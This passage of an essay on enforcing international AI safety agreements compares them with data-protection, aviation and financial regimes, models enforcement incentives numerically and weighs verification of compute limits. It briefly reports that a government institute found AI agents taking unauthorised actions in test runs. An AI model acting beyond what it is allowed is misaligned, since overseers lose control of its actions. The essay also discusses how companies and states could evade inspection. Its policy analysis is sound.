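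Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's scores and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies can game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not reflect. By Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same score before that stage, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on one index of abilities. Each company also measures itself on its own private code, so scores are not comparable between companies.

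Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, even perfect compliance with a perplexity limit would slow progress by half at most. That would be means-ends decoupling, in which everyone follows the rule but the danger keeps growing.

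### The argument from data law

The experience of data protection suggests a pessimistic argument about all these proposals:

1. States join an agreement for the benefit of joining.
2. They keep the benefit however they behave afterwards.
3. Outsiders have trouble seeing the gap between a state's promises and its practice.
4. Enforcement therefore lapses.

Japan's Supplementary Rules fit this argument most closely. Japan adopted them to obtain an adequacy decision, the Commission has never withdrawn such a decision over weak enforcement, and in more than four years nobody investigated whether companies followed the rules. But the conclusion also assumes that enforcement brings the government little benefit at home. South Korea also wrote special rules for Europe, and its regulator became the most active of the six compared earlier, partly because Koreans were angry about leaks. So the argument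 describes a risk, and its premises have to be checked separately for AI.

For most countries, the motive for joining an AI safety agreement would matter less than it does in data protection. Nearly every country has companies that misuse personal data, but the most capable AI models come mainly from the United States and China. If Uruguay joined a treaty on AI training for the prestige and never appointed an inspector, it would have no frontier developer to inspect anyway. That would change if developers moved their computing to countries that do not inspect, as shipowners register vessels where the rules are light. An agreement therefore needs only a few governments to enforce it sincerely, but it would need minimum standards wherever someone could build a large computing site.

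### Whether the benefit depends on conduct

Some regimes are stricter than the Commission. The FAA restricted airlines from India, Mexico and Thailand when their governments neglected inspection, and FATF puts countries on its grey list for weak practice. Other airlines could replace the flights that the United States refused to Thai carriers, but members of a certification scheme that shut out the United States would lose many of the AI models, chips and cloud services their companies use. FATF has just given the United States a low rating on company ownership for the second time, with mild consequences. A certification scheme would probably be strict with countries that have no AI developers and lenient with the two that matter most.

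A government could also satisfy the inspectors without changing much. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether companies will apply EU rules on AI worldwide. One side argues that developers can split compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere and supplying the full risk documents only where a law demands them. The other argues that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary by country. If the first side is right, certification could produce only good paperwork for export.

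Under a treaty in which both countries limit AI training, the United States would benefit from China's restraint, and China could punish a breach by resuming training. This threat is more credible than a threat to revoke an adequacy decision, because China would not have to sacrifice trade to carry it out and might even want an excuse to resume. That also makes the agreement fragile, since a false alarm could end it as surely as a real breach.

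### What outsiders can see

Misuse of personal data leaves few traces, but a frontier training run needs a building full of chips, a large supply of electricity and months of work. Satellites can photograph the construction. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips take 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors can also count chips as they leave the factory, because very few companies make the most advanced ones.

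This advantage shrinks as the limit falls, so a stricter limit is harder to verify. The draft agreement of 2025 sets its ban at 10²⁴ operations, which 100 chips would also take 116 days to reach, and those chips would fit in a small room. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the limit would have to fall over time to restrain equally capable models. Smuggling is another problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024.

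AI development inside a building is much harder to observe than the building itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Companies would be even less willing to give such access to an inspector from a rival state. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. An agreement that limits abilities would therefore face a measurement problem that a limit on chips avoids.

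Outsiders learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of July 2026 because the companies disclosed them. Britain's AI Security Institute found nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action across ten of its own test runs. Independent testers can find such behaviour, but they need access, and the institute depends on developers' cooperation to get it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot now see what happens in AI companies, and describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its own risk staff.

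### National champions and breaches that nobody can repair

Walter found that governments tolerate mock compliance where a rule hurts a few powerful domestic firms. AI safety rules would be an extreme case, because the American and Chinese governments regard their leading developers as strategic assets and a pause ordered in one country would help the other's companies. Data protection authorities have mostly earned their reputations by fining foreign companies. South Korea's large fine on SK Telecom shows that a state can punish an important domestic firm, though a fine for a data leak does not stop a company from running its network.

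The possible harm from a dangerous AI model is also harder to reverse than the harm from a poorly enforced privacy law. When a regulator neglects its work for five years, many people suffer, but its successor can start enforcing the law and the harm declines. A company that trains a dangerous model can copy it in hours, and if someone steals or publishes the copy, no later order can retrieve it. An agreement meant to prevent a single catastrophe therefore has to work nearly every time, while inspectors could tolerate some evasion of a privacy law.

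The severity of the harm is also a reason to hope that governments will enforce AI safety agreements. Aviation regulators check foreign airlines partly because an unsafe aircraft could crash on their own territory. Governments that host AI developers would also suffer from a serious failure, perhaps before others, so they have a domestic reason to enforce safety rules. Japan had no such reason when it promised to protect Europeans' hotel bookings.

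### A certification scheme in numbers

The inequality used earlier can show how one scheme might affect its members differently. Enforcement is in a country's interest if qL + D > c, where q is the yearly chance that outsiders discover neglect, L is the average loss that follows, D is the benefit at home and c is the cost of enforcement. The numbers below are again invented. Inspectors who visit every four years and notice neglect 60% of the time give a q of 15%, while resident inspectors raise it to 95%. Exclusion from trade would cost either kind of country 200, so L is 200 multiplied by the chance that the other members exclude the offender. D is zero for now. Enforcement costs 2 in a country without a frontier developer and 60 in a country with one, because it delays the country's leading company.

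| Country and inspection | q | Chance of exclusion | qL | c | Worth enforcing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No developer, visits every four years | 15% | 30% | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Developer, visits every four years | 15% | 5% | 1.5 | 60 | No |
| Developer, visits every four years | 15% | 100% | 30 | 60 | No |
| Developer, resident inspectors | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 60 | No |
| Developer, resident inspectors | 95% | 35% | 66.5 | 60 | Yes |

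If inspectors visited every four years, even a certainty of exclusion would not persuade the country that hosts a developer to comply. Resident inspectors would persuade it only if the chance of exclusion were at least 32%, which is high for a country whose technology the other members rely on.

A government's beliefs about risk can outweigh all of this. If a disaster would cost the host country 10,000 and its government thinks enforcement cuts the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points, D is 10, and the chance of exclusion needed to make it enforce the rules falls only to 26%. If it thinks the cut is 0.8 points, D is 80 and it would enforce the rules without any scheme. Convincing evidence of danger might therefore increase enforcement more than a trade penalty would. Governments would still enforce less than is best for the world, because D leaves out the harm to other countries.

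The inequality also assumes that a government can be negligent for years before outsiders catch it, and that catching it late is still useful. A forbidden training run of 116 days would fit easily between two visits. A visit on a random day in the four years would have an 8% chance of falling during the run, and no chance if the inspectors announced it in advance and the company waited until afterward to start.

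### What a better agreement would need

Members of an AI safety agreement should inspect a country before granting it the benefit. The European Commission approved Japan before inspection and lost most of its leverage, whereas FATF inspects a country before taking it off the grey list. An AI certificate should also expire unless the members renew it. The EU's adequacy decisions for Britain work this way, and British ministers treated renewal as urgent.

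Members also need penalties small enough to use. Withdrawing an adequacy decision would harm a whole economy, which helps to explain why the Commission is reluctant to do it. The FAA's freeze on new flights is mild enough to use against large trading partners. The equivalent for AI might be to halt new chip exports while letting existing data centres keep running. Members could keep full exclusion in reserve.

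Examiners should rate practice separately from law. FATF's separate ratings showed that practice lagged far behind law, and there are early signs of the same gap in AI. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, governments address similar subjects but differ in whether their rules are binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Examiners should also be separate from trade negotiators, unlike at the Commission, whose officials review its partners and also negotiate trade.

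International AI safety agreements will need evidence that does not come from the government under review. Japan's regulator could not say whether companies complied, because it had never checked. Galexia found hundreds of false Safe Harbor claims because the members were on a public list. A public register of large computing sites would give researchers and journalists a similar starting point. The register would not show what happens inside the sites, so resident evaluators and protected whistleblowers matter more for AI than they did for company websites. Both major challenges to American data transfers began with documents that Snowden leaked.

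Unclear duties give everybody an excuse to wait, as they have under South Korea's AI law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) studies earlier efforts to align technical rules in fields such as nanotechnology and telecommunications, and lists early definitions and verification among its lessons. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define the work that would count towards a limit on the computing companies use to make AI more capable. Because companies could relabel their work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave the company less computing for safety research. Any grace period should have an end date in the agreement itself, like the EU's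 for general-purpose models, so that a ministry cannot extend it under pressure.

Finally, people should be able to enforce an agreement's rules in their own countries. Kenyans won court cases using a privacy act that their government may have passed for reasons other than protecting privacy, and Simmons found that the torture convention worked best where citizens could organise and sue. An AI agreement could require members to give employees, customers and campaign groups a right to complain to a court. This would have more effect in the United States than in China, which is a problem for a treaty that depends on both.

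### Whether a paper agreement is better than none

Supporters of a weak agreement can point to much of the same evidence. Korea's data regulator fined little in its first year and a great deal five years later. The FTC ignored Safe Harbor for eight years and then brought dozens of cases. Companies missed deadlines under the Seoul commitments, but outsiders now have written thresholds that they can quote back at the companies. Schwab and colleagues also report an argument by the think tank Chatham House that governments will not really coordinate until an AI crisis has crossed borders, and even then only where they have institutions to extend. If so, a weak agreement signed now would give governments something to strengthen when they want to coordinate.

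A weak agreement can also do harm. Hathaway suggested that a treaty nobody monitors may relieve a government of pressure to change. Safe Harbor allowed companies to move Europeans' data for fifteen years, although most members failed Galexia's check of a single principle. For AI, the worst case is a limit that careful developers obey while others cheat, because the careful developers would fall behind while everybody believed the danger was under control. Some weak privacy laws improved slowly over a decade, but slow improvement is less valuable when one breach could be irreparable.

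A modest agreement to report incidents, register large computing sites and let evaluators in does little harm if it fails, and it produces the information that a stricter treaty would need. If an agreement opens markets or certifies countries as safe before anyone has inspected them, governments lose their leverage from the first day. They would do better to wait than to sign such an agreement.
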